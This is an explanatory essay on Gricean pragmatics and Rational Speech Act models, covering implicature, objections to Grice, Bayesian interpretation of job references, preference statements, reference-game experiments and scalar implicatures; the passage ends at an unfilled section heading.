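# Gricean Pragmatics and Rational Speech Act Models: Interpreting What a Speaker Means

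## What a speaker means beyond what the words say

Pragmatics is the study of how people use language to mean things on particular occasions, and how listeners work out what they meant. Much of the field goes back to Paul Grice (1913–1988), a British philosopher who tried to explain how people can mean things they never say and how others understand them. His best-known example is a job reference.

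Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, imagines a teacher writing a letter about a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that Mr. X has an excellent command of English and has attended tutorials regularly. Both statements are complimentary and may be true, but no sensible hiring committee would consider Mr. X after reading them.

Grice sets out the committee's reasoning step by step. The teacher is willing to help, or he would not have written at all. He could say more, because Mr. X was his pupil, and he knows that the committee wants more than this. So he must want to convey something he is reluctant to write down, and that makes sense only if he thinks Mr. X is no good at philosophy.

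The message depends on each of those steps. If the same letter came from someone who had taught Mr. X only English, the committee would learn that his English is good but nothing about his philosophy.

### Grice's theory

An utterance is what a speaker says or writes on one occasion. Its literal content is what the words conventionally mean, before anyone reasons about the speaker. Grice calls this "what is said", and he allows that even this depends on some context. To know what someone has said with "He is in the grip of a vice", a listener needs to know who "he" is and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. An implicature, a word Grice coined, is something a speaker means without saying it, which the listener has to work out. When the teacher said that Mr. X's English is excellent, he implicated that Mr. X is a poor philosopher.

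Grice's explanation starts from the idea that talk is usually a joint activity with some purpose that both parties accept, even if the purpose is vague and shifts as they go. Speakers therefore expect each other to follow what he called the Cooperative Principle: "Make your conversational contribution such as is required" by that purpose, at that point in the exchange. Under it he put four groups of more specific expectations, the maxims:

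- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. (Grice had doubts about the second half, since a rule about relevance might already cover it.)
- Quality: try to make your contribution true. Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: "Be relevant."
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

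Most of these maxims apply outside language too, and they are not rules of etiquette. In Grice's example, if you are helping someone mend a car and she needs four screws, she expects you to hand her four, not two or six. He was less sure why people are entitled to expect this of each other. He considered treating a conversation as a kind of contract, but gave up the idea because it does not fit quarrels or letters. This is a little awkward because his most famous example is a letter of recommendation. He hoped to show that anyone who cares about informing and influencing other people has good reason to follow the maxims, but he admitted that he could not yet prove it.

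The maxims are most interesting when a speaker breaks one, and the effect depends on whether she does so quietly or openly. A speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead. For example, a teacher who fills two pages with sincere praise but leaves out that he twice caught the student plagiarising has broken Quantity. The committee will come away with a false picture because they cannot see that anything is missing. A speaker who flouts a maxim breaks it openly. Mr. X's teacher gives so little information that the committee cannot fail to notice, and he knows it. They must work out how a man who is still cooperating could have written such a letter, and the implicature is the explanation they reach.

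Grice lists two other ways to fall short. A speaker can opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"), or two maxims can clash. Suppose A and B are planning a holiday in France, and A would like to visit a friend if the detour is not too long. A asks where the friend lives, and B answers "Somewhere in the South of France." That is less than A needs, but if B does not know the town, she could say more only by guessing, which Quality rules out. So B implicates that she does not know the town.

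### Telling implicatures from literal content

One test is whether the speaker can take the suggestion back without contradicting herself. Grice called this cancellability, and Blome-Tillmann's *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)* distinguishes two versions of it. In the explicit version, the speaker adds a clause that denies the suggestion. Asked whether Karl is a good philosopher, someone may reply that he has beautiful handwriting, which suggests that he is not, and then add that he is a brilliant philosopher too. This may sound odd to the listener, but it is consistent. "John is a bachelor, but he is married" is contradictory, because being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor".

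In contextual cancellation, the situation cancels the implicature. Kent Bach's handbook chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* gives an example. You ask a friend about her dinner at an expensive restaurant and she replies, "It didn't make me sick." You would infer that the food was not very good. But if you had both just heard about an outbreak of food poisoning there, you could not infer anything about the cooking from her reply.

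The cancellability test has exceptions. Suppose an official asks whether you or your spouse is 65 or older or blind, and you answer "I am 67". You have conveyed that the answer is yes, and you cannot cancel this because it follows logically from your age. Blome-Tillmann therefore restricts the test to implicatures that the literal content does not entail.

Grice also requires that an implicature be calculable, meaning that a listener must be able to work it out by argument, even if in practice he grasps it immediately. The argument may draw on the conventional meaning of the words, the Cooperative Principle and its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this available and know that they do. In "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave," the speaker suggests, without quite saying so, that Englishmen are brave as such. Listeners don't need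 the maxims to see this because the word "therefore" conveys it. Grice called such suggestions conventional implicatures, and the ones that listeners can calculate conversational implicatures. He did not claim that listeners consciously go through the steps. On Blome-Tillmann's reading, the calculation is a rational reconstruction, and the actual mental process may be quite different.

Some conversational implicatures, which Grice called particularized, depend on a particular situation. A man standing beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him, "There is a garage round the corner." She implicates that the garage is open, or at least may be, and has petrol to sell. The same sentence would not implicate this if she said it to someone who wanted a landmark for finding a friend's house. Other implicatures, which Grice called generalized, accompany a form of words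 unless something unusual blocks them. "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally implicates that the woman is not X's wife, mother or sister. Grice explains that the speaker did not specify the relationship when she might have, so the listener assumes she was not in a position to. Blome-Tillmann thinks the two kinds differ only in degree, by how often the implicature arises across ordinary contexts.

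Grice himself noticed a problem with that last example. If "a woman" suggests a woman unconnected with X, then "I broke a finger yesterday" should suggest somebody else's finger, but it suggests the speaker's own.

### Davis's objection

Wayne Davis thinks cases like this refute the theory. He argues in a book (Davis 1998), and again in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Implicature*, that for nearly every implicature the maxims seem to predict correctly, the same reasoning predicts others that nobody draws.

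Davis's main example is "Some athletes smoke", which usually conveys that not all of them do. The Gricean derivation is that a cooperative speaker would have said "all" if she could, so she must believe that "all" is false. But "several athletes smoke" is also more informative than what she said, and so is "13% of all athletes smoke". By the same argument, she implicates that it is not the case that several athletes smoke, which is absurd. Davis concludes that the original derivation looks convincing only because we already knew what the sentence implicates.

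He makes the same argument about Grice's example of the friend in France. Grice takes B's vague answer to show that B does not know the town. If Grice had reasoned as people do about the athletes, he could have concluded that the friend does not live in the southernmost part of France, since B could have said "the southernmost part" and did not.

Grice's definition faces a further problem even when the listener has all the context he needs. It requires that the listener *has* to attribute a certain belief to the speaker in order to go on seeing her as cooperative. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" could mean that she did not eat them all, that she does not know whether she did, or, by way of understatement, that she ate all of them. Each would be a reasonable contribution, so the listener does not have to settle on any one of them. Grice partly conceded this at the end of his paper.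 He wrote that where several explanations are possible, the implicature is the disjunction of them, and if the list is open-ended, the implicature is to that extent indeterminate. Davis replies that this abandons the definition.

Griceans usually reply that Davis makes the listener's job seem harder than it is. Saul (2001), in *Wayne A. Davis, Implicature*, points out that Grice never asked anyone to derive implicatures from the maxims alone. Listeners can also use background knowledge, which can include knowledge of how people in a community usually talk. For example, English speakers know that "war is war" conveys that war is terrible, while "a war's a war" conveys that one war is much like another. They couldn't derive this from any principle of cooperation, but knowing it leaves them few candidate meanings.

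Shared purposes also narrow the possible interpretations. A and B are planning a route, so they need to know which town the friend lives in. If B knew the town, she could easily have named it, and her not knowing explains why she didn't. The other reading, that the friend lives somewhere other than the far south, doesn't explain why she left out the town. So Davis's two readings are not equally plausible.

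Saul acknowledges that this does not solve the problem. She imagines a reference that reads, in full, "Desmond uses lovely fonts." The writer could mean that Desmond is a poor philosopher, that the committee should not hire him, or that she does not think well of him. Any of these would make sense of the letter, and the same is true of the letter about Mr. X. The ambiguity makes little practical difference to the committee, since Desmond does not get the job on any of the three readings. It would matter more with "I cannot recommend Claudette highly enough", which could mean that Claudette is superb or that she is dreadful. Saul once came across this sentence in a real letter about someone else. In her version, the writer intends praise, and it has never occurred to her that anyone could read it the other way.

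Blome-Tillmann argues instead that the maxims were only ever meant as a criterion for recognising implicatures, so it is no objection that they predict too many. Davis replies that a criterion that keeps giving false positives is not much use. Blome-Tillmann also grants that the theory becomes less attractive to linguists and psychologists if it no longer predicts or explains anything. This is a serious drawback, since they wanted the theory for prediction and explanation.

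A more promising repair, which Davis credits to Patrick Rysiew, is to have the listener look for a belief that the speaker is *likely* to hold, rather than one she must hold. Davis objects that a speaker can implicate something even when the available evidence does not favour it over its rivals. That is a fair objection to a definition of implicature, since what Claudette's referee meant did not depend on what the committee could tell. But a listener can do without a definition as long as he knows which reading is most likely and how confident to be in it.

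### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out such a bet. It determines how far to shift a belief given new evidence, which depends on how probable that evidence would be under each possibility you are considering.

Go back to the letter, with some invented numbers. Suppose that, before opening the envelope, the committee thinks 80% of applicants are good at philosophy and 20% are weak. Suppose also that teachers of good students hardly ever write a letter that mentions only English and attendance, say 1 time in 100, while teachers of weak students, who are looking for something kind to say, write one 30 times in 100. Now picture 1,000 applicants. The 800 good ones produce 8 such letters and the 200 weak ones produce 60. Of the 68 letters, 60 concern weak students, so the probability that Mr. X is weak has gone from 20% to about 88%. As a formula:

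$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{letter}) = \frac{P(\text{letter} \mid \text{weak}) \times P(\text{weak})}{P(\text{letter})} = \frac{0.30 \times 0.20}{0.068} \approx 0.88$$

The bar means "given". $P(\text{weak})$ is the prior, the probability the committee assigned to the student being weak before reading the letter, and the result on the left is the posterior. The 0.068 is the overall probability of getting such a letter, whichever kind of student it describes.

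The inference that Mr. X is weak depends on an assumption about how teachers choose their words, namely that they write such a letter for 1 in 100 good students but 30 in 100 weak ones. Suppose the committee knows that this particular teacher is a man of few words who writes the same letter for 30 in 100 students, whether they are good or not. Then he would write it for 240 of 800 good students and 60 of 200 weak ones. The probability that Mr. X is weak would be 60 out of 300, or 20%, the same as before the committee read the letter. The letter would no longer implicate that he is weak, even though Grice's maxims are unchanged.

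Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, describe a "probabilistic turn" in the study of meaning, in which rational speech act (RSA) models restate broadly Gricean accounts in these Bayesian terms. The theory can now treat rival readings as more or less probable, where previously a reading was simply required or not. Davis's question about "several" remains, because someone still has to decide which alternatives (other things the speaker could have said) to include in the calculation.

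### Statements of preference

The examples so far have concerned facts, such as whether Mr. X can do philosophy or where a friend lives. When people talk about what they want, their meaning can differ just as much from their words. A preference statement is any utterance or answer that gives evidence of what a person wants or values, such as a request, a survey reply, or a piece of advice.

If you ask a friend where to have dinner and she says "I don't mind", a simple Gricean reading is that she has no preference, because the maxim of Quantity would have led her to state one. But she might also say this out of politeness, if she were reluctant to go for Thai food and equally reluctant to impose. Grice mentioned "Be polite" as a further maxim that people normally observe.

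When people say they have no preference, listeners mostly do not take them at face value. *You Must Have a Preference* (Kim, Zwebner and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies of joint decisions, some real and some hypothetical, in which one person claimed to have no preference. Listeners tended to infer that the speaker had a preference she was not disclosing, and that it was probably unlike their own. They found the decision harder, liked the speaker slightly less, and ended up choosing something they themselves enjoyed less. The speakers did not anticipate any of these effects.

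Those findings concern what listeners infer, and listeners can be wrong. In CU Boulder's *Should we see ‘Barbie’ or ‘Oppenheimer?’* (2023), Alix Barasch, one of the researchers, says that people claim to have no preference because they want to be nice or because they do not care much. She adds that listeners assume there is a preference because people rarely lack opinions. In Bayesian terms, the listener's conclusion comes mostly from the prior. If nearly everybody has a preference, and polite people say "I don't mind" almost as readily as indifferent ones, then hearing it should barely change the listener's belief that the speaker has a preference. Barasch advises people who are truly indifferent to rule out one option anyway, or at least narrow the choice to a category.

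To calculate with preferences, a modeller has to write them down as numbers. A reward function is a numerical statement of what someone wants, here usually a list of weights on the features of the options. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, used one with eight weights to represent what a traveller wants from a flight, each weight lying between −1 and 1. Three are enough to show how it works. Say a traveller puts a weight of 1 on flying with Delta, −0.5 on each hundred dollars of the fare, and −0.5 on each stop. To score a flight, multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results:

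| Flight | Delta (weight 1) | Fare (weight −0.5 per $100) | Stops (weight −0.5 each) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Delta, $300, one stop | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| B: another airline, $250, nonstop | 0 | −1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |

Only the comparison matters, so the scores can be negative. This traveller prefers A. Suppose she tells her travel agent that she doesn't mind which airline she flies with. An agent who takes her at her word sets the first weight to zero, A's score drops to −2.0, and he books her on B. If she was only being polite and the weight was still 1, he has booked the flight she likes less.

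## “Blue”: working out which object a speaker means

Nobody can list everything Mr. X's teacher might have written instead, so the probability of his letter is hard to estimate. The first RSA model avoids this difficulty by using a situation where the list is short. A blue square, a blue circle and a green square lie on a table. A speaker wants a listener to pick out one of them and says "blue", having been allowed only one word from four: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

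Taken literally, "blue" rules out the green square and fits the blue square and the blue circle equally well. But if the speaker had meant the circle, she could have said "circle", which fits nothing else on the table. She had no equally specific word for the blue square, because "square" also fits two objects. The blue square is therefore the better guess. How much better depends on how carefully she chooses her words and on what else the listener knows.

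### The equations

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, work through the model with these same three objects. It starts with a literal listener, L0, who knows what the words mean but gives no thought to why anyone would choose them:

$$L_0(o \mid u) \propto T(u,o) \times P(o)$$

Here $o$ is an object and $u$ an utterance. $T(u,o)$ is 1 if the utterance is true of the object and 0 if it is not, and $P(o)$ is the prior probability that the speaker means that object. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to": work out the right-hand side for every object, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, L0 ends up with these beliefs:

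| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The modelled speaker, S1, knows which object she means and considers what L0 would make of each word. She gives each word a utility:

$$U(u,o) = \log L_0(o \mid u) - C(u)$$

The logarithm scores how well the word gets her object across. It is 0 if L0 would be certain of the right object, about −0.69 if he would give it a probability of 0.5, and minus infinity if he would rule it out. $C(u)$ is the cost of the utterance, meaning the effort of producing it, which might be higher for a long or unusual word. She then chooses among the words with these probabilities:

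$$S_1(u \mid o) \propto \exp\left(\alpha \, U(u,o)\right)$$

The exponential turns utilities into nonnegative numbers, so better words are more probable and false ones have zero probability. The rationality parameter α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best word. Scontras and colleagues point out that this one rule contains versions of Grice's maxims of Quality (say only what is true), Quantity (be informative) and Manner (save effort).

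The pragmatic listener, L1, applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice:

$$L_1(o \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid o) \times P(o)$$

When utterance cost is zero, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and S1's probabilities are proportional to L0's beliefs raised to the power α. At α = 1, a speaker who means the blue circle can say "blue", and L0 would pick the right object half the time, or "circle", and L0 would always pick it. "Circle" is twice as likely to succeed, so she says it two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" would each succeed half the time, so she says them equally often.

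If there are 900 such speakers, 300 for each object, then 150 of those who mean the blue square say "blue", and 100 of those who mean the blue circle do. Nobody who means the green square says it. So of the 250 people who say "blue", 150 mean the blue square, and L1 gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

A more careful speaker makes the inference stronger:

| α | How often S1 says "blue" for the blue circle | L1's probability for the blue square |
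|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

When α is near 0, the speaker picks a true word at random, so her choice carries no information beyond the word's literal meaning. When α is large, she almost never says "blue" for the circle, so L1 is almost certain that she means the square when she says it.

### Priors, costs and alternatives

The listener may have other reasons to expect one of the objects. Suppose the circle is the one people usually talk about, with a prior of 0.6, while each square has 0.2. Modellers disagree about whether L0 should share these priors; here L0 keeps equal ones. If L1 took "blue" literally, he would give the blue square a probability of 0.25. Reasoning about a speaker with α = 1 raises this to 0.33, but he still thinks the circle is more likely. With α = 4 he gives the square 0.74, because a speaker that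 careful would hardly ever say "blue" when she meant the circle.

Cost can remove the inference. If the priors are equal again and "circle" is an awkward word with a cost of 0.69, its utility for the blue circle drops to that of "blue", so S1 says "blue" half the time whichever blue object she means. She may have avoided "circle" only because it is awkward, so L1 returns to 50/50 between the two blue objects, whatever the value of α.

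The result also depends on which other words the speaker could have used. If "circle" were not in the vocabulary, a speaker who meant the blue circle would have to say "blue", while one who meant the blue square could still say "square". At α = 1, L1 would then favour the circle by two to one.

### Signalling games

The set-up goes back to the American philosopher David Lewis, who used signalling games in the 1960s to explain how conventions of meaning could arise. A sender who knows the state of the world sends a signal to a receiver who does not, and the receiver has to act on it. Both win if the act suits the state. In a reference game like the one with the three objects, the state is the object the sender means, and the receiver's act is to choose an object. The main difference from Lewis's problem is that the words already have meanings.

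*Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework*, a blog post, describes the regress that two clever players face: to interpret your utterance, I need to know how you expected me to interpret it, which depends on what you thought I would think about you, and so on. Models called iterated best response stop the regress by limiting how many steps each player reasons. Players at level 0 speak or interpret literally, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to someone one level below. RSA uses a short chain of this kind, from L0 to S1 to L1, but replaces the speaker's perfect best reply with a choice governed by α. With the three objects, a longer chain of perfect reasoners would not change anyone's choices.

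### The betting experiment

Frank and Goodman (2012) tested the model in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. They recruited 745 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small paid tasks. Each person saw one set of three objects, which varied in two of three properties (colour, shape and texture), and divided $100 in bets among the possible answers.

One group of 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. Another 263 acted as listeners. They were told that a speaker had used a word such as "blue", and they bet on which object she meant. The remaining 276 supplied the prior, which is how much each object stands out before the listener takes the word's meaning into account. Frank and Goodman had no formula for this, so they measured it by telling the group that the speaker had used a word the participants did not know and asking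 them to bet on the object anyway.

Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and assumed that every word takes the same effort to say, so they did not tune the model to the answers. The model's predictions for speakers correlated at 0.98 with the average bets, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For listeners, with the measured salience as the prior, the correlation was 0.99. Some of these cases were too easy, since a listener who hears "green" when only one object is green has nothing to work out. Without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100, the correlation was 0.87.

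Frank and Goodman's results support the claim that the model predicts people's average judgments. They provide little evidence about whether individual listeners perform the model's steps, imagining a speaker who is herself imagining a literal listener. Each person answered only one question, and the analysis pooled the answers.

### A literal listener does about as well

Even the claim about averages needs to be checked against a simpler model, which might predict the same averages. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) examined the items Frank and Goodman had given people. In about a third of them, the word fitted only one object, and in about 40%, reasoning could not settle which object the speaker meant. Only about 17% were like the "blue" example, where thinking about the speaker points to one object.

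They therefore built a rival model, a literal listener that does not reason about informative speakers. It rules out the objects that the word does not fit and assigns probability to the rest according to their salience. In the first of three experiments, with 3,374 participants, the literal listener's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with people's choices, against 0.87 for RSA. With predictions of 0 and 100 excluded, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52. Both differences were statistically significant.

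The most useful comparison is in the contexts like the "blue" example. Sikos and colleagues used pictures of things like boots and mitts, so a typical set was a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. The objects were about equally salient. A purely literal listener should therefore choose the blue boot about half the time when he hears either "blue" or "boot", while RSA with α = 1 puts it at about 60% for both words. The listeners chose it this often:

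| Experiment | After "blue" | After "boot" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 46% |
| 2 | 64% | 45% |
| 3, with a story about defusing a bomb | 61% | 37% |

After a colour word, people in the second and third experiments did roughly what RSA predicts, and Sikos and colleagues regard the even split in the first experiment as a fluke. People showed no sign of the inference after a shape word, even when the story gave them a reason to take care. The researchers found evidence of pragmatic reasoning in only two of the 24 conditions they tested, both with colour words.

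They suggest that people expect a noun when somebody names an object, so an adjective such as "blue" makes them stop and think. They doubt that building this preference into the speaker would help RSA, but it would help a little. In their first experiment, speakers describing the blue boot said "boot" 68% of the time and "blue" 32%. If S1 has a cost for colour words that reproduces this split, L1 chooses the blue boot 63% of the time after "blue" and 57% after "boot". The model then correctly predicts a stronger inference from the colour word, but it still predicts that listeners will favour the blue boot after "boot", which they did not.

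Salience also explains some of RSA's successes. In one example, the speaker says "blue" and the objects are two identical blue boots and a blue mitt. S1 would normally call the mitt "mitt", so reasoning about her counts against it. But the mitt stands out as the only one of its kind, and 69% of people in the first experiment picked it when they had not understood the word. When they heard "blue", 79% picked it. With the salience figures as the prior, the literal listener model predicts that 69% will choose the mitt, and RSA, at α = 1, predicts 58%. RSA predicts the most popular choice correctly only because the prior outweighs its reasoning about the speaker.

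Sikos and colleagues acknowledge that people in the salience task knew a speaker was trying to pick something out, so their answers may already include some thought about what speakers tend to mention. The literal listener model would then include some reasoning about speakers, but not the reasoning that RSA describes, which is about why the speaker chose this word rather than another.

The evidence for the model is much better for speakers. When the marked object was the blue mitt, 94% said "mitt" rather than "blue", and when it was the green boot, 90% said "green". Across all the contexts, the correlation between S1 and the speakers' choices was 0.93. So the model predicts the average choices of both speakers and listeners, but in these one-off games, a model of a listener who ignores the speaker's reasons predicts the listeners' averages about as well.

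### Averages and individuals

An experimenter has to ask the same person more than once to find out what individuals do. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) had each listener play 66 rounds and analysed the choices of 51 listeners. The objects were monsters and robots wearing hats or scarves, and the messages were pictures, with no message for "robot" or "scarf".

The gaps in the vocabulary allowed Franke and Degen to separate easier inferences from harder ones. If the original game with coloured shapes had no word "square", a speaker who meant the blue square could say only "blue", while one who meant the blue circle could say "blue" or "circle". Even speakers who chose among true words at random would say "blue" twice as often for the blue square as for the blue circle. A listener could therefore favour the square without assuming that speakers try to be informative.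 Franke and Degen call such a person an exhaustive listener and rounds of this kind simple.

When "square" is available again, a random speaker says "blue" half the time for either blue object, so an exhaustive listener cannot choose between them. Only a listener who expects the speaker to prefer informative words can favour the square. The listener who can solve these complex rounds is the L1 of the RSA model, whom Franke and Degen call Gricean.

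On average, people chose the object that L1 favours in 77% of simple rounds and 57% of complex ones. After Franke and Degen fitted α and a small error rate and added measured salience, RSA's predictions correlated with the averages at 0.997 across speakers and listeners. From these averages alone, they might have concluded that people are Gricean listeners who make some mistakes.

The individual results look quite different. According to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, which reviews these data, a given player in a given kind of round either chose at about chance or picked the favoured object at least 75% of the time. Franke and Degen estimated that about 30% of listeners were literal, 56% exhaustive and only 14% Gricean. The listeners' choices were tens of billions of times more probable under this mixture than under a population in which 95% of listeners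 are Gricean.

Speakers again came closer to the theory. In a separate experiment, Franke and Degen estimated that about 84% of speakers chose messages as S1 does. The data slightly favoured a population in which 95% of speakers are Gricean over an unrestricted mixture, but were strongly against one in which 99% are.

An average can hide this kind of variety. Franke and Degen give the example of a group in which half the people seek risk and half avoid it to the same degree. On average the group is indifferent to risk, though nobody in it is. Similarly, RSA can predict listeners' average responses very well even when few of them reason as L1 does. Their study supports RSA as a model of average responses but counts against the claim that listeners in general perform the model's steps.

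Defenders of RSA can reply that it was never meant to describe those steps. Degen (2023) notes in *The Rational Speech Act Framework* that modellers usually treat the literal listener as a "dummy" component, without suggesting that such people exist. On this view, the model specifies what a good interpreter would conclude but not how anyone reaches that conclusion. Grice saw his own derivations in much the same way. The reply is reasonable, but it means the model has to be judged by its predictions, and in the one-off listener games those were no better than the literal listener's.

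### Asking people why

Franke and Degen used people's choices to infer how they reasoned. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*, repeated the listener experiment, but at the end they also asked each participant to repeat one simple and one complex round and explain their choices.

In the simple rounds, participants explained 27.5% of their correct answers by something other than guessing or reasoning about what else the speaker could have said. Most of these people had picked the creature that looked most like the message. In one set, the hat in the message faced the same way as the robot's hat, and the robot happened to be the right answer. Many of these participants scored close to 100% on the simple rounds, so their choices alone would have made them look like good reasoners.

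Mayn and Demberg then made every feature available as a message, so reasoning about the speaker could no longer favour either candidate in the simple rounds. Even so, 89% of the people who gave one of these other reasons chose the object that had been correct before the change. In another version, they changed which creatures and accessories the speaker could name but kept the logic of each round the same. The gap between simple and complex rounds was about a fifth as large as in their replication and could not be distinguished from zero. With plain shapes and colours, the gap was clear again, though smaller than in the replication.

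People do not always describe their own reasoning accurately, and some may have made up a justification afterwards. But their explanations were related to how they chose. Of those who gave the correct reasoning for a simple round, 89% had chosen correctly both times they saw it, compared with only 32% of those who said they had guessed. This is better evidence that some individuals consider what the speaker could have said. It is also evidence that a high score does not prove that someone did so.

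In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, Mayn and Demberg (2026) gave the shapes and colours task to 254 players and compared the performance of 167 of them with their scores on other tests. People who did well on tests of logical reasoning drew more of the inferences, as did people with better Theory of Mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking. They found no evidence that working memory mattered. It would be odd for these two abilities to predict performance if players were only choosing whatever caught their eye. The study therefore indirectly supports the idea that some people reason about the speaker, although it does not show that they follow the RSA steps.

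Mayn and Demberg have particular doubts about the exhaustive listener, the type Franke and Degen found most often. This listener is supposed to assume that the speaker picks true messages at random. In earlier work, Mayn and Demberg paired people with a simple computer program that did this, and explained how it worked. The participants should have noticed that the program had only one possible message for some objects. Instead they treated the message as ambiguous. So people who solve the simple rounds and fail the complex ones are probably doing something else, and nobody has yet modeled it well.

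In her dissertation, *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, Mayn (2026) finds that listeners may take an ambiguous message literally or draw an implicature from it, depending on how competent and cooperative they think the speaker is. They revise this opinion quickly as they play. In the original game, a listener who has seen a speaker choose her words carelessly should assume a low α and, when she says "blue", go back to treating the square and the circle as about equally likely.

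## “Some of the apples are red”: why hearers infer “not all”

“Circle” was an alternative to “blue” only because a blue circle was on the table, but “some” and “all” are alternatives in many more contexts. Suppose someone looks at three apples in a bowl and says, “Some of the apples are red.” Most listeners conclude that not all three are red, although the sentence would be literally true if they were. Linguists call this inference from a weaker word (“some”) to the denial of a stronger one (“all”) a scalar implicature.

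There are at least five theories of why listeners infer "not all" from "some". They mostly predict the same conclusion in a case like this, but they differ on how listeners reach it, and so on how long the inference takes, how much it depends on the situation, and what happens when "some" is part of a longer sentence.

### Five explanations

The linguist Laurence Horn proposed in the 1970s that languages contain ready-made scales, which are sets of words ranked by how informative they are. "Some" and "all" form one scale, and "possible" and "certain" form another. When a speaker picks the weaker word, the listener infers that the stronger one does not apply. Davis asked why "some athletes smoke" does not also implicate that it is false that several do. Horn's scales give a quick answer, which is that "several" is not on the scale, but its absence still needs to be explained.

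Horn's scales still rely on Grice's reasoning. As Degen points out, that reasoning works only if “all” would have been relevant and the speaker knows whether all the apples are red. Linguists call the second condition the competence assumption. Without it, the listener can conclude only that the speaker doesn't know that all the apples are red.

Stephen Levinson thought it impractical for listeners to go through all this every time. People articulate words slowly, and he argued that listeners compensate by drawing common inferences automatically. On his view, "some" implies "not all" by default, and the listener withdraws the inference if the context rules it out. Noveck and Sperber (2007), in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics*, doubt that this would save effort. A listener who had to withdraw the inference a third of the time would spend effort drawing it every time and more effort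 withdrawing it, so working it out only when needed might take less effort overall.

Dan Sperber has a stake in this debate, since he and Deirdre Wilson developed a rival view called relevance theory. On their account, a listener looks for an interpretation with enough useful consequences to be worth the effort, and stops when he finds one. In an example from Noveck and Sperber, Henry has agreed to fetch the dessert as soon as guests begin to arrive for a dinner party, and Jane shouts, “Some of the guests have arrived.” Henry should leave now, however many have come, and he need not wonder whether everyone has. But if he is waiting for the last guest before he puts the fish in the oven, and Jane knows it, he will take her to mean that not everyone is there.

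Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector think the inference comes from grammar. They propose that a sentence can contain a silent operator meaning roughly “only”, so one reading of “Some of the apples are red” is “Only some of the apples are red”. The listener still has to decide which reading the speaker intended, but he doesn't have to derive “not all” from her reasons for not saying “all”. On a related view, which *Embedded implicatures?!?* calls lexicalist, the word “some” is itself ambiguous.

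The best argument for putting the inference in the grammar comes from longer sentences, for example “Every child ate some of her apples.” A listener who reasons about the whole sentence rejects the stronger alternative, “Every child ate all of her apples”, and infers only that at least one child left some apples. But the sentence can also suggest that every child left some. A silent “only” placed next to “some” gives this reading directly, while a Gricean account needs a further assumption, such as that the children all behaved alike.

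Gricean reasoning does better with “Bob believes that some of the apples are red.” Denying the stronger sentence gives “Bob does not believe that all of them are red”, which would be true even if he had no opinion. But if the listener assumes that Bob has an opinion about whether all of them are red, the listener can conclude that Bob thinks not all of them are.

### The calculation

In RSA, “not all” follows from the speaker's choice between words, as it did with “blue”. Suppose zero, one, two and three red apples are equally likely, the speaker can say “none”, “some” or “all” at no cost, and α = 1. If all three are red, L0 assigns that state a probability of 1 after hearing “all” and 1/3 after hearing “some”. S1 therefore says “all” three quarters of the time and “some” one quarter of the time. If one or two are red, “some” is the speaker's only true option.

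| | 0 red | 1 red | 2 red | 3 red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0's belief after “some” | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| How often S1 says “some” | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| L1's belief after “some” | 0 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |

The probability that all the apples are red falls from 1/3 for L0 to 1/9 for L1. With α = 2, it would fall to 1/21.

The same model provides a better answer to Davis about “several”. Suppose there are ten apples, any number from zero to ten is equally likely to be red, and the speaker can also say “several”, meaning at least three. After “some”, the probability that all ten are red falls from 10% for L0 to under 2% for L1. The probability that fewer than three are red rises from 20% to 39%, which is a shift in the direction Davis described but far too small to amount to a denial that several are red. “Several” is only slightly more informative than “some”, so a speaker who could have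 said “several” will often say “some”. An exact figure such as “13%” would be much more informative, but most speakers don't know it.

The theories make these predictions:

| Theory | Speed | Context | “Some” inside a longer sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn's scales | No firm prediction, though the reasoning looks slow | “All” must be relevant and the speaker informed | Inference from the whole sentence |
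| Levinson's defaults | “Not all” comes first; withdrawing it takes time | Arises unless the context cancels it | Possible, since the inference comes with the word |
| Relevance theory | Literal reading is faster, unless the context favours “not all” | Depends on what matters to the listener | Possible, since listeners can narrow a word's meaning |
| Grammatical account | No prediction by itself | Helps the listener choose a reading | Possible wherever the operator can go |
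| RSA | No prediction by itself | Varies with priors, alternatives and the speaker's knowledge | Whole sentence only, in the basic model |

### Does the inference take time?

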